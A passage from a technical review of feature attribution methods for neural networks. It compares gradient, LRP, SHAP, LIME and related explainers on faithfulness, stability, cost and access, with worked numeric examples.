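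Cai and colleagues compared gradient-based methods of both kinds on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and the transformer Swin-T. They scored each method by the gap in accuracy between keeping its top-ranked features and removing them, summed over many cut-offs, where a higher score is better.

| Method | Kind | ResNet50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Model-only | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| Gradient times input | Model-only | 13.0 | 2.1 |
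| Integrated Gradients | Model-only | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| SmoothGrad | Sampling-based | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Expected Gradients | Sampling-based | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Sampling-based | 30.1 | 30.1 |

On ResNet50, Integrated Gradients beat two of the three sampling-based methods. On Swin-T, it did only slightly better than a random ranking, and all three sampling-based methods beat all three model-only ones. Smoothed Integrated Gradients, which adds noise to the points along the line from the reference point to the input, did best on both networks.

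Cai and colleagues suggest that the collapse on Swin-T may happen because the gradient is nearly flat along most of the line, or because the effects of different features cancel there. For f = (x1 − x2)², the two features are equal on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both slopes are zero and Integrated Gradients gives neither feature any credit, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Noise moves the points off the line, where the slopes are no longer zero.

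However, the test is not neutral, because it fills in removed features with the same reference point that Integrated Gradients uses. Cai and colleagues also expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the gradient, and they took that order in the results as a sign that their test works. The Swin-T result is more persuasive because it contradicted this expectation.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) compares these families with LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored 80 image patches instead of individual pixels. On selectivity, where lower is better, LRP with the γ-rule (LRP-γ) did best at 3.93, followed by LRP-ε (4.28), SmoothGrad (4.43), DeepLIFT (4.52), KernelSHAP (4.73), LIME (4.76) and the plain gradient (5.03). The order was very different in the pointing game, which checks whether the highest attribution falls on the object. KernelSHAP scored 0.965, LIME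 0.926 and LRP-γ 0.842.

The pointing game measures agreement with people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Oliva and Lago-Fernández illustrate the difference with a photograph of a parachutist. Grad-CAM's top 1% of pixels were all blue sky, outside the box that people had drawn around the object. But when given only those pixels, the classifier still predicted the right answer with 96% confidence, so the sky was evidence for this model.

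These benchmarks do not show that either kind of explanation is more faithful in general. On images, methods that use gradients or pass credit through the network mostly did better than LIME and KernelSHAP, which use only the model's outputs. But this difference reflects access to the model's internals, and among the methods that use gradients, the best results came from one that also samples.

### What complete attributions cannot tell

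People often want to use an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method that is both complete and linear can guarantee that such predictions are correct. This includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.

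The theorem concerns a choice between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature slightly raises the output" and "raising it slightly lowers the output". A person sees the attribution and picks one. Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would be right half the time under either hypothesis. The theorem implies that no rule for reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better combination of success rates than guessing.

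The theorem requires that the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, which holds for ReLU networks of reasonable size. It also requires that the reference point, or some of the background data, lie outside the neighbourhood.

A pair of one-feature models shows why the result holds. Let the input be 2 and the reference point 0:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1)

Both models output 0 at the reference point and 2 at the input, so any complete method must attribute 2 to the feature in both cases. But raising the feature to 2.1 raises f to 2.1 and lowers g to 1.9. The attribution correctly accounts for the difference from the reference point, but it can't be used to tell the models apart. With more features, we can likewise change a function between the reference point and the neighbourhood of x until it has the desired attributions, without changing it near x.

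The running example contains such cases. Integrated Gradients gives x2 an attribution of −1 from the baseline (0, 0) and 0 from the baseline (1, 1), although the model's slope in x2 at (2, 2) is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measured result. In general, a Shapley value near zero does not imply this.

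The theorem concerns the worst case, so an attribution may still be a useful hint for a particular model. But Bilodeau and colleagues report that these methods also fail on average, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. The gradient answers questions about extremely small changes to the input. For larger changes, they recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on many inputs chosen to answer it. The theorem applies equally to Integrated Gradients and SHAP, so it gives no reason to prefer one kind of explanation to the other.

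### When is an explanation informative?

Günther and colleagues ask what someone can learn from an explanation about the model's predictions for other inputs. Their answer depends on what the person already knows, which they represent by a class of possible models, such as all decision trees. The prediction at input x lets the person rule out every model in the class that gives a different output there, and the explanation lets them also rule out every model that would have received a different explanation.

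An explanation is informative if, for large enough random samples of other inputs, there is a positive probability that it rules out some combination of outputs that the models could have produced on the sample. An explanation that almost never does this is uninformative, even if it rules out a few models, because the remaining models can still produce every combination that was possible before.

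Günther and colleagues prove the following for data spread over the whole input space:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slopes; all polynomials | Functions whose slopes are limited and cannot change too fast; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| Interventional SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |

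If a model's slopes can change at any rate, knowing its gradient at x rules out no pattern of predictions on a finite sample of other inputs. Suppose an explanation gives the gradient at x as (4, 1), and take any model that has the right output at x but a different gradient. Some neighbourhood of x contains none of the sample, so we can bend the function inside it until the gradient at x is (4, 1), while keeping the output at x and everything outside the neighbourhood the same. The new model fits the explanation and makes the same predictions on the sample as the old one. This proof fails if slopes can change only at a limited rate, because a different gradient at x then forces different outputs in a whole region around x, and some samples will include points there.

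The argument for SHAP is similar. The attributions at x depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can fit any sample inside tiny boxes that avoid all such points.

An "uninformative" explanation can be perfectly faithful to one prediction but unreliable as a guide to the next. For sums of deep trees that each use one feature, for example, SHAP recovers every tree's contribution exactly and is still uninformative. The theorems also concern models of unlimited complexity, whereas any real network has a fixed number of units. This limit may be too loose to help in practice, since a large network's output can still change very sharply.

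Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with information about how stable the model or the explanation is. They show that a gradient becomes informative if it is known to stay stable around x. For a ReLU network, OpenBox provides this information by reporting the boundaries of the linear region that contains x. For a large network, how informative these boundaries are depends on how many real inputs fall into the same region as x.

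## Why do explanations change between runs and between similar inputs?

In the running example, SmoothGrad draws noisy copies of the input (2, 2) with noise of 1, and each copy has one of four gradients. In about 65% of copies both units are on, and the gradient is (4, 1). In the rest, the noise switches off one or both units, and the gradient is (2, −1), (2, 2) or (0, 0). The average over very many copies is (3.15, 0.71). With only 50 copies, the average changes slightly each time SmoothGrad is repeated on the same model and input, so the method lacks run-to-run stability.

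Model-only methods repeat exactly. They can still lack input-to-input stability, meaning that two nearly identical inputs receive very different attributions.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

The typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. In the example, the slope for x2 has a standard deviation of about 0.87 from copy to copy, so the typical error of the average slope is 0.87/√50, or about 0.12, with 50 copies and about 0.012 with 5,000.

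Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use a result called Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples are enough. If every sample lies in a range of width R, the average is within t of its long-run value with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of samples is

m = R² · ln(2/δ) / (2·t²)

The slope for x2 lies between −1 and 2, so the range R is 3, and the formula gives about 1,660 samples for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. About 300 samples would normally be enough here, but the formula gives a higher number because it uses only the range.

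LIME and KernelSHAP follow roughly the same square-root rule. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran each method several times on the same 120 predictions from a random forest that uses 12 census features to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of the total attribution typically moved by 0.09 percentage points between KernelSHAP runs and by 0.44 between LIME runs. However, the sampling budgets were unequal. KernelSHAP tried 1,500 subsets of features with 40 background rows each, while LIME used 5,000 altered copies.

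*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports less reassuring results from running KernelSHAP five times on each fixed model, with a new background of 100 examples for each run. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature came first in about 96% of runs. The attributions changed little even on the credit data, so the ranking probably changed because several features had nearly equal attributions and a tiny change was enough to reorder them.

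Redrawing the background adds variation that evaluating more feature subsets cannot remove. In the running example, if KernelSHAP evaluates all four subsets but draws a single background point from (0, 0) and (1, 3), it returns either (4, 0) or (3.5, −1.5), depending on the draw.

Fixing the random seed makes any of these methods repeat exactly, but it only selects one of the possible answers. This matters particularly for LIME because, as *Green LIME* notes, a feature can raise the prediction in one run and lower it in another. Replacing the background with a few cluster centres also made runs much more alike on the credit data, but in 78% to 90% of comparisons the top three features differed markedly from those for the full background.

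Noise between runs can also hide real differences. Patel used two methods to round people's ages into 3, 5 or 10 groups before passing them to the same forest. The rounding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its run-to-run noise in all six versions, but LIME's did so in only two. In the other four, someone comparing two single LIME explanations could not have distinguished the effect of rounding from that of a rerun.

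### Crossing a boundary

The second unit of the running example switches on where x1 + x2 exceeds 3. Two inputs on either side of that line show what happens to the attributions:

| | At (1.49, 1.49) | At (1.51, 1.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (4, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2.98, −1.49) | (6.04, 1.51) |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | (2.98, −1.49) | (3.04, −1.49) |
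| SmoothGrad, noise of 1 | (2.48, 0.24) | (2.51, 0.26) |

The output barely changes, but with gradient times input, the contribution of x1 doubles and the contribution of x2 changes sign. The constant offsets these changes by going from 0 to −6. The Integrated Gradients attributions hardly change, because the second unit is on for less than 1% of the line from zero to the input.

Integrated Gradients can also jump between similar inputs. For min(x1, x2), it attributes the whole output of 2 to x2 at (2.01, 2) and to x1 at (2, 2.01), because the line from zero to each input stays on one side of the boundary x1 = x2. Shapley values with a zero baseline are (1, 1) at both inputs. Networks without biases are especially prone to these jumps, because Integrated Gradients from zero equals gradient times input there and so jumps wherever that does.

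The gradient jumps because the slopes differ on the two sides of the line, so the jump is not an error. OpenBox's explanations for neighbouring images matched perfectly only when the coefficients were the same. Contributions computed as gradient times input are harder to defend, because they apply the new slope all the way back to zero, where it does not hold.

A sampling-based method's explanations may also differ between similar inputs just because the method draws new samples. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites experiments in which methods that alter the input were less consistent across similar inputs than gradient-based ones. Unless the explanations for both inputs use the same random draws, a test like this partly measures run-to-run noise.

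### Why deep gradients are noisy

A network with one input and two ReLUs per layer shows how depth makes gradients erratic. Let each layer compute

t(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5)

The first layer's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. A second layer turns the single peak into two, a third makes four, and ten layers, with only 20 ReLUs in total, make 512. The output still lies between 0 and 1, but its slope is either 1,024 or −1,024 and changes sign about every 0.001 as x increases.

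Each layer doubled both the size of the slope and the number of boundaries. Trained networks are far less regular, but their slopes also multiply from layer to layer. A unit that switches on or off adds or removes every route through it. Binder and colleagues cite two studies in which deeper networks had noisier gradients.

### Does smoothing remove noise or hide what the network does?

At x = 0.3 in the ten-layer network, SmoothGrad with noise of 0.05 returns a slope of almost zero, because the rising and falling stretches cancel. This correctly shows that larger values of x don't generally produce larger outputs around 0.3, but it is badly wrong about the effect of raising x by 0.0001, which changes the output by about 0.1. Whether the discarded detail was noise therefore depends on whether someone wanted to know the general trend or the effect of a tiny change.

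The smoothed explanation also depends on how the network responds to noisy inputs, which training can change. In *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) further trained ResNet50 on images with random noise and altered brightness, and SmoothGrad's maps became visibly worse. They argue that the network had learned to ignore the kind of noise SmoothGrad adds, so the noisy copies no longer revealed much about how it classified ordinary images.

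This is plausible, but the evidence is a figure with example maps. The training changed brightness as well as adding noise, so the figure cannot show which caused the decline. A less attractive map could also accurately reflect the retrained network.

Luo and colleagues propose dropping a large share of the pixels at random instead of adding noise, because they found that the network represents such images more like natural ones. They report that their method beats SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on every network tested, as measured by the mutual information between the image and its map, or how much the map reveals about the image. A copy of the image would get the highest possible score without explaining anything about the network, so this result is weak evidence of faithfulness.

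Researchers also average LRP attributions over altered copies, and Binder and colleagues studied how quickly those averages settle. Their analysis covers LRP-β, a rule that divides relevance separately among the inputs that raised a unit's sum and those that lowered it:

share of input j = (1 + β) · (its part of the positive total) − β · (its part of the negative total)

With β = 0, LRP-β is the z+ rule. Averages of LRP-β and of gradients both converge with the square root of the sample count, but the range R in Hoeffding's formula differs. For gradients, the bound on R grows with the size of the weights in every layer. For LRP-β, the bound does not depend on the weights, and for β = 0 it is 1, because every share is positive and the shares add up to 1. The bound is less useful for other values of β. With β = 1 and 50 layers, it is about 10^30.

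The researchers tested this on three image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They averaged attributions over two separate sets of altered copies and measured the distance between the averages. For ResNet-50 with 25 noisy copies per set, the distance was 447 times as large for squared gradients as for LRP-β with β = 0. Most of that gap came from differences in scale, and the ratio fell to 2.2 when the researchers rescaled all the averages to the same length. With β = 1, the ratio after rescaling was about 1.

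Binder and colleagues say that independence from the weights explains LRP's weak reaction to randomised weights. The z+ rule thus settles quickly for much the same reason that it fails the randomisation check, and an attribution that ignored the network completely would need only one sample to settle.

### Softening the gates instead of sampling

Satkiewicz and colleagues try to get the benefits of smoothing without random samples. Their soft gates, described earlier, replace each ReLU's 0 or 1 with Φ(z/σ) in the backward pass only, so the network's predictions don't change. In the running example, the gradient jumps from (2, −1) to (4, 1) across the boundary. With soft gates and σ = 0.6, the coefficients change only from (2.96, −0.02) to (3.01, 0.03).

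The formula matches an average over noisy inputs only if the units switch independently. Passing the output of one ReLU through a second changes nothing, because that output is already zero or positive. If the sum entering the first ReLU is 0 and the noise is symmetric, the two units always switch together and are on half the time, so the average slope is 1/2. Softening the gates separately instead gives 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. The redundant ReLU halves the explanation without changing the function, so softened gates lack implementation invariance.

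To test the approach, Satkiewicz and colleagues took four procedures that use gradients, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and replaced the gradients with pullbacks, the coefficients a network applies to its input. They call the resulting family Semantic Pullbacks. In the two ReLU networks, ResNet-50 and VGG11, pullbacks differ from gradients only because of the softening, which is applied to ReLUs and max-pooling layers. In PVT, an image transformer, they also differ because the attention weights and normalisation factors are frozen.

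They compared each pair on 1,000 ImageNet images with five measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation, for a total of 60 comparisons across the three networks. Pullbacks did better in 46, worse in 7, and the other 7 were inconclusive. Pullbacks did better in 33 of the 40 comparisons on the ReLU networks but in only 13 of the 20 on PVT, where they did worse in 5.

Max Sensitivity is the largest change in an attribution when the image changes slightly. Pullbacks beat gradients on it in 11 of 12 comparisons. On ResNet-50, Satkiewicz and colleagues report 0.95 for the gradient, 0.79 for Integrated Gradients, 0.64 for SmoothGrad and 0.12 for softened gates without any sampling. A map that never changed would score a perfect 0, so stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Pullbacks also did better in every comparison on infidelity, which a constant map would not be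 expected to do. Results on the two correlation-based measures were more mixed.

### Bounds that cover a whole neighbourhood

Formal verification can guarantee what happens at every nearby input, which samples and softened gates cannot, because it calculates limits on a network's values for a whole range of inputs at once. In the running example, if x1 and x2 each vary between 1.75 and 2.25, the first unit's sum, 2·x1 − x2, lies between 1.25 and 2.75, and the second unit's sum, x1 + x2 − 3, lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Both sums stay above zero, so both units stay on and the gradient is (4, 1) at every point in this range.

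The same intervals limit the output to between 2.25 and 5.75, but the actual range is 2.75 to 5.25. The calculation gives too wide a range because it treats the two units separately, which allows x2 to be high in one and low in the other at the same time.

*Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues) turns such limits into an attribution method called EVA. EVA takes the highest score another class could reach within the neighbourhood and subtracts the lowest score the predicted class could reach there. It then repeats the calculation with a group of features held at their actual values, and scores the group by how much the difference falls.

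Suppose the other class in the running example has a constant score. With exact limits, holding x1 at 2 raises the lowest output from 2.75 to 3.75, while holding x2 at 2 raises it only to 3. EVA therefore gives x1 an importance of 1 and x2 an importance of 0.25. With the looser limits from the intervals, x1 still gets 1, but the importance of x2 triples to 0.75, even though both calculations cover every input in the square.

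Tighter limits also helped in practice. On handwritten digits, the tightest available limits improved EVA's deletion score from 0.148 to 0.089, where lower is better. The best of the other methods scored 0.185. Such limits required too much computation for large ImageNet classifiers, so Fel and colleagues sampled altered images to estimate the range of values at a late layer and applied verification only from that layer onward. This version loses the guarantee, and its deletion score was slightly worse than those of the gradient and SmoothGrad.

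Verification can also identify which features are enough to determine a prediction. A set of features is "sufficient" if fixing their values guarantees the same predicted class however the others vary within given limits. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) find the smallest such set for networks that process each feature separately and add up the results.

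For example, suppose an input is approved with a score of 3, a score below 0 would mean rejection, and three features could lower the score by at most 4, 1.5 and 1. Fixing the first feature is enough to guarantee approval, because the other two together can lower the score by only 2.5. The algorithm uses verification to find how far each feature could push the score towards the opposite decision. It then ranks the features by that amount and searches for the shortest list that guarantees the same decision when fixed.

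The researchers then replaced each verification step with 1,000 evenly spaced test values. This found smaller sets, averaging 2.7 features instead of 3.8 on one credit dataset and 3.0 instead of 5.6 on another. But only 31% and 25% of those sets, respectively, were sufficient, because the test values missed narrow peaks and dips. Evenly spaced values involve no randomness, so every run would have produced the same insufficient sets.

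Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification does not yet scale to the largest models. For ordinary networks, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient set can grow exponentially with the number of features. A sufficient set also does not show how much each feature contributed.

### Explanations after retraining

Even a stable method can give a different explanation when someone retrains the model. If x2 always equals x1 in the data, the models x1, x2 and ½·x1 + ½·x2 make identical predictions. Gradient times input gives all the credit to x1 in the first model, all of it to x2 in the second, and half to each in the third.

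In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. There was one model for each combination of 100 divisions of the patients into training and test sets and 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Mean accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strongly and weakly regularised models. Yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of the 100 divisions for strongly regularised models, and in none for weakly regularised models.

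SHAP is deterministic for logistic regression, so sampling cannot have caused these differences. A model-only method such as gradient times input would show them too, because both methods multiply each gene's weight by a measure of its activity, and the weights changed.

Other studies compare the two sources of variation. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), repeating TreeSHAP on the same model produced no variance and repeating KernelSHAP produced a variance of 0.007, while the variance between models was 0.145. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that retraining usually mattered more on small datasets and the explainer's own randomness more on large ones. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the order of importance was unstable for 23% of feature pairs across 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

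Retrained models compute their predictions differently, so this variation is not an error for someone who wants to know why one particular model rejected a loan application. But it is a problem for a biologist who treats the top genes as a discovery about cancer.

A common remedy is to average explanations over many models. Bensmail simulated researchers who averaged over a range of regularisation strengths and reported the top 50 genes. On average, 41 of the 50 also appeared in the top 50 of some single model, but which model depended mainly on where the researcher had centred the range. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports. In 43 of them, the list mixed the genes typical of strong and weak regularisation more fully than any of the models behind it, so it did not explain any model the researcher had tested.

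## What do the two kinds cost, and what access do they need?

For the housing network with 13 features, gradient times input explains a prediction with one forward and one backward pass. Exact Shapley values require the network's average output for every combination of present features, called a coalition, and 13 features have 2^13 = 8,192 coalitions. With 100 background points to fill in the absent features, this takes 819,200 evaluations of the network.

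A computer can often run a small network on every coalition (subset) of a few features in seconds, but each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. An image of 784 pixels has about 10^236, so for most models the practical choice is between deterministic decomposition, which takes a few passes through the network, and LIME or SHAP estimates from a limited number of queries.

### Counting passes and queries

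| Method | Typical work per explanation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP | One forward and one backward pass | Weights |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Weights |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 forward and backward passes | Weights |
| LIME | Hundreds or thousands of queries | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Hundreds or thousands of subsets, times the number of background points | Outputs and background data |
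| Exact Shapley values | 2^d coalitions for d features, times the number of background points | Outputs and background data |

Background data can account for most of the computation. In Patel's census experiment, LIME used 5,000 queries per explanation, while KernelSHAP used 60,000 because it ran every subset with 40 background rows.

Sarpong and Commey also multiply their estimate of KernelSHAP's computation by the number of features. That factor applies to simpler estimators that measure one feature's effect at a time. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) counts one query per subset, because KernelSHAP uses each output to estimate every feature's Shapley value.

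A query needs only a forward pass. A backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as one or two forward passes, and it needs the intermediate values of every layer in memory. A computer can run many queries at once if the model is small, but with a large language model, a thousand queries may take hundreds of times as long as one.

### Why trees are an exception

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees without trying every coalition of features. A tree outputs the value of the leaf that the input reaches, so the algorithm can calculate each leaf's contributions separately and add them up. Only the features tested on the path to a leaf affect whether an input reaches it. The algorithm can ignore the others for that leaf, because adding features that contribute nothing doesn't change the Shapley values of the rest.

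Suppose an input must pass tests on three different features to reach a leaf with value 9, and the input passes all three while the reference point fails all three. The leaf contributes its 9 only if all three features are present, so each gets 3, however many other features the model has.

TreeSHAP can also use training counts instead of a reference point. At a split on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. The weight of a leaf is then a product with one factor per feature on its path. Since the Shapley formula gives all coalitions of the same size the same weight, the algorithm can keep one running total for each size instead of listing the coalitions.

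For a tree ensemble, the work grows in proportion to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. With 100 trees, 64 leaves per tree and a depth of 6, this product is 230,400, regardless of the number of features. Neural networks generally have no such shortcut, because a unit usually depends on all the inputs at once.

### Borrowing trees to save queries

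Trees can also reduce the computation needed to explain other models. Witter and colleagues fit trees to a sample of a model's outputs, compute the trees' exact Shapley values, and then use sampling to correct for the trees' errors.

The running example shows why this helps. With (1, 1) as the reference point, the Shapley value of x1 is 3. A simple way to estimate it is to pick one of the four coalitions at random and double the output, with a minus sign if x1 is absent. Now suppose a tree fitted to other samples predicts 4 if x1 is present and 0 otherwise. Its own Shapley value for x1 is 4, and the sampling only has to estimate the correction:

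| Features present | Output | Simple estimate | Tree's prediction | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | −2 | 0 | 4 − 2·1 = 2 |
| x1 only | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 + 2·(−1) = 2 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 − 2·0 = 4 |
| Both | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 + 2·0 = 4 |

Both columns of estimates average 3, but the simple estimates range from −2 to 8 and the corrected ones only from 2 to 4. The corrected estimates therefore need fewer samples, even though the tree was wrong.

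On eight tabular datasets, with 40 queries per feature, the method's average squared error was 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, a version of KernelSHAP that samples subsets more efficiently. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, so KernelSHAP might need six or seven times as many queries to match that accuracy. However, for datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was a random forest, which other trees can approximate unusually well. With few queries per feature, the method was less accurate than KernelSHAP.

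Reducing the number of model runs matters most for language models, because a prompt can contain hundreds of words and each run takes a lot of computation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also fits trees, but it uses them to find interactions, which are effects that features have only in combination, as well as the effects of single words. An earlier method, SPEX, needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions among 100 features. ProxySPEX gave equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many.

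ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, records the model's outputs, fits decision trees to them, and extracts the largest interactions from the trees. Trees suit this task because they build combinations one feature at a time, and the interactions in these models tend to have a similar structure. In two tasks, when a combination of features was among the most important, on average over 80% of the combinations made by removing one of its features were also among the most important.

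Explaining one prediction still takes many runs of the model. Butler and colleagues tested budgets of between 2 and 8 times n·log2(n) runs for n features. That is 9,216 to 36,864 runs for a 512-word film review with one feature per word, and 768 to 3,072 for a 64-sentence passage with one feature per sentence.

The measured speedup over SPEX was about 3 times for DistilBERT, a small language model, and 5 times for CLIP, which matches images with captions. This is smaller than the reduction in queries because fitting the trees also takes time, so the speedup should grow when each query is slower.

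Witter and colleagues report that ProxySPEX estimates Shapley values better than KernelSHAP with up to about five queries per feature, but worse with more. ProxySPEX's estimates are not guaranteed to approach the exact values as the number of queries grows, while those from Witter and colleagues' own method do.

Grouping words reduces the number of model calls far more than a better estimator can. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains why a model continued a description of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, with golfing, hiking and cooking. It treats the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as five features and replaces them with alternatives such as Sarah and Seattle. Five features have only 32 coalitions, so exact Shapley values would take 32 prompts for one set of alternatives. The city contributed most to "golfing",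 followed by the occupation. The drawback of grouping is that words outside the chosen groups get no attribution.

### When a model-only explanation is expensive

Model-only methods need few computing resources when they explain one number, but Golden's detached Jacobian for Llama 3.2 3B contains a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix for every token. For 10 tokens, that is about 94 million numbers, which take up 377 megabytes at 32-bit precision. For 1,000 tokens, it is 9.4 billion, about three times the number of weights in the model.

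Computing the full Jacobian by ordinary backward passes takes one pass for each of the 3,072 outputs. But explaining the score of a single predicted token takes only one backward pass, with the same parts frozen. This pass gives 30,720 slopes. Multiplying them by the embeddings and adding up the results for each token gives 10 contributions.

The order of multiplication also affects the amount of computation. NNexplainer and LRP-0 give the same result on a ReLU network, but NNexplainer carries a separate column for each feature forwards through the network, while LRP-0 carries a single list backwards. For a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units, and 10 outputs, working forwards takes about 37 million multiplications, compared with about 250,000 for working backwards from one output. The difference hardly matters when there are only 13 features.

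Describing the whole network takes much more work than explaining one prediction. Even the small ten-layer network in the discussion of noisy gradients has 1,024 linear regions between 0 and 1, and each added layer doubles that number, so listing every region soon becomes impossible.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) counted the regions that contained data. For a spam filter, the training emails occupied 195 regions when the network had one hidden layer of 8 units and 1,981 when it had three layers with 28 units in total. In networks that read handwritten digits from raw pixels, nearly every image was in its own region. Their method, Re3, therefore finds only the region containing the input being explained, using one mask and one matrix multiplication per layer.

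### Recovering exact coefficients through an interface

A customer who can only send inputs to a company's model and read its outputs cannot run a backward pass, and is normally limited to methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP.

Someone without a model's weights can sometimes recover exactly what a backward pass would have shown. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this, called OpenAPI, that needs only the model's outputs through an API (an interface through which one program uses another). Inside a linear region, a model with d features has d coefficients and a constant, so d + 1 outputs are enough to solve for them. OpenAPI uses one more output to check the solution.

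In the running example, the unknowns are two coefficients and a constant. The network outputs 4 at (2, 2), 4.4 at (2.1, 2) and 4.1 at (2, 2.1), and these three values determine the formula 4·x1 + x2 − 6. The formula predicts 3.7 at a fourth point, (1.9, 2.1), which matches the network's output. If the fourth point had been (1, 1), the formula would have predicted −1 while the network output 1, which would show that the points did not all lie in the same region.

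The full method works as follows:

1. Draw d + 1 random points from a small cube around the input and query the model at each.
2. Turn the predicted probabilities into logarithms of their ratios, which are linear within a region.
3. Look for one linear formula that fits these points and the input exactly.
4. If there is none, halve the width of the cube and start again with new points.

OpenAPI samples its points at random, so a wrong formula has zero probability of passing the check if the arithmetic is exact. Its answer therefore does not depend on which points it draws. LIME's linear fit has no such guarantee, because its altered copies may come from many regions.

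Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on networks that classified 784-pixel images of digits and clothing. Each round used 785 new queries, and an explanation took an average of 10.3 to 10.8 rounds, depending on the network, or roughly 8,000 to 8,500 queries. With access to the weights, one backward pass per class would have given the same coefficients.

Rounding error limits OpenAPI in practice. If the model is almost certain of its prediction and the cube is tiny, the probabilities barely differ from point to point, and the solution becomes unstable. An interface that reports only two decimal places would cause the same problem much sooner. OpenAPI also requires linear regions, so it does not work for transformers.

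### Explaining a closed model through an open one

Even sampling methods are often awkward to use with language-model services. Captum, the software library that Miglani and colleagues describe, measures how altering a prompt changes the probability of a chosen response, but a service that returns only text does not provide this probability. Generating a new response to every altered prompt is expensive, and a small change to the prompt can produce a completely different text.

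*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) avoids this by asking the closed model, gpt-4o-mini in the experiments, for a response only once. It then hides parts of the prompt and uses Qwen-8B, a smaller model with open weights, to measure how likely the same response remains. As in LIME, a weighted linear fit turns these measurements into scores for the words or sentences in the prompt. The weights depend on distances between Qwen-8B's representations of the original and altered prompts.

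The resulting scores measure how much each part of the prompt makes the response more or less predictable to Qwen. They do not show why gpt-4o-mini wrote it. If gpt-4o-mini answered a question from memory, but Qwen could predict the answer only from a supplied document, the method would give the document high scores even though gpt-4o-mini had not used it.

Picov and Goru compared their method, RoPE-LIME, on 50 questions with gSMILE, which queries the closed model for every altered prompt. Both methods used 60 altered prompts per question. They measured how well each method's top-ranked words matched five words that people had marked as influential. RoPE-LIME scored 0.51 and gSMILE 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. In a second experiment, RoPE-LIME was better than removing one sentence at a time at finding the sentences that people had marked as supporting an answer.

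These tests compared the scores with people's judgements, so they show that the scores are plausible, but not that they are faithful to gpt-4o-mini. A more direct test of faithfulness would remove the top-ranked sentences from the prompt and ask gpt-4o-mini the question again, which would take only a few extra calls per question. If the answers changed no more often than when random sentences were removed, we could learn little about the closed model from the scores.
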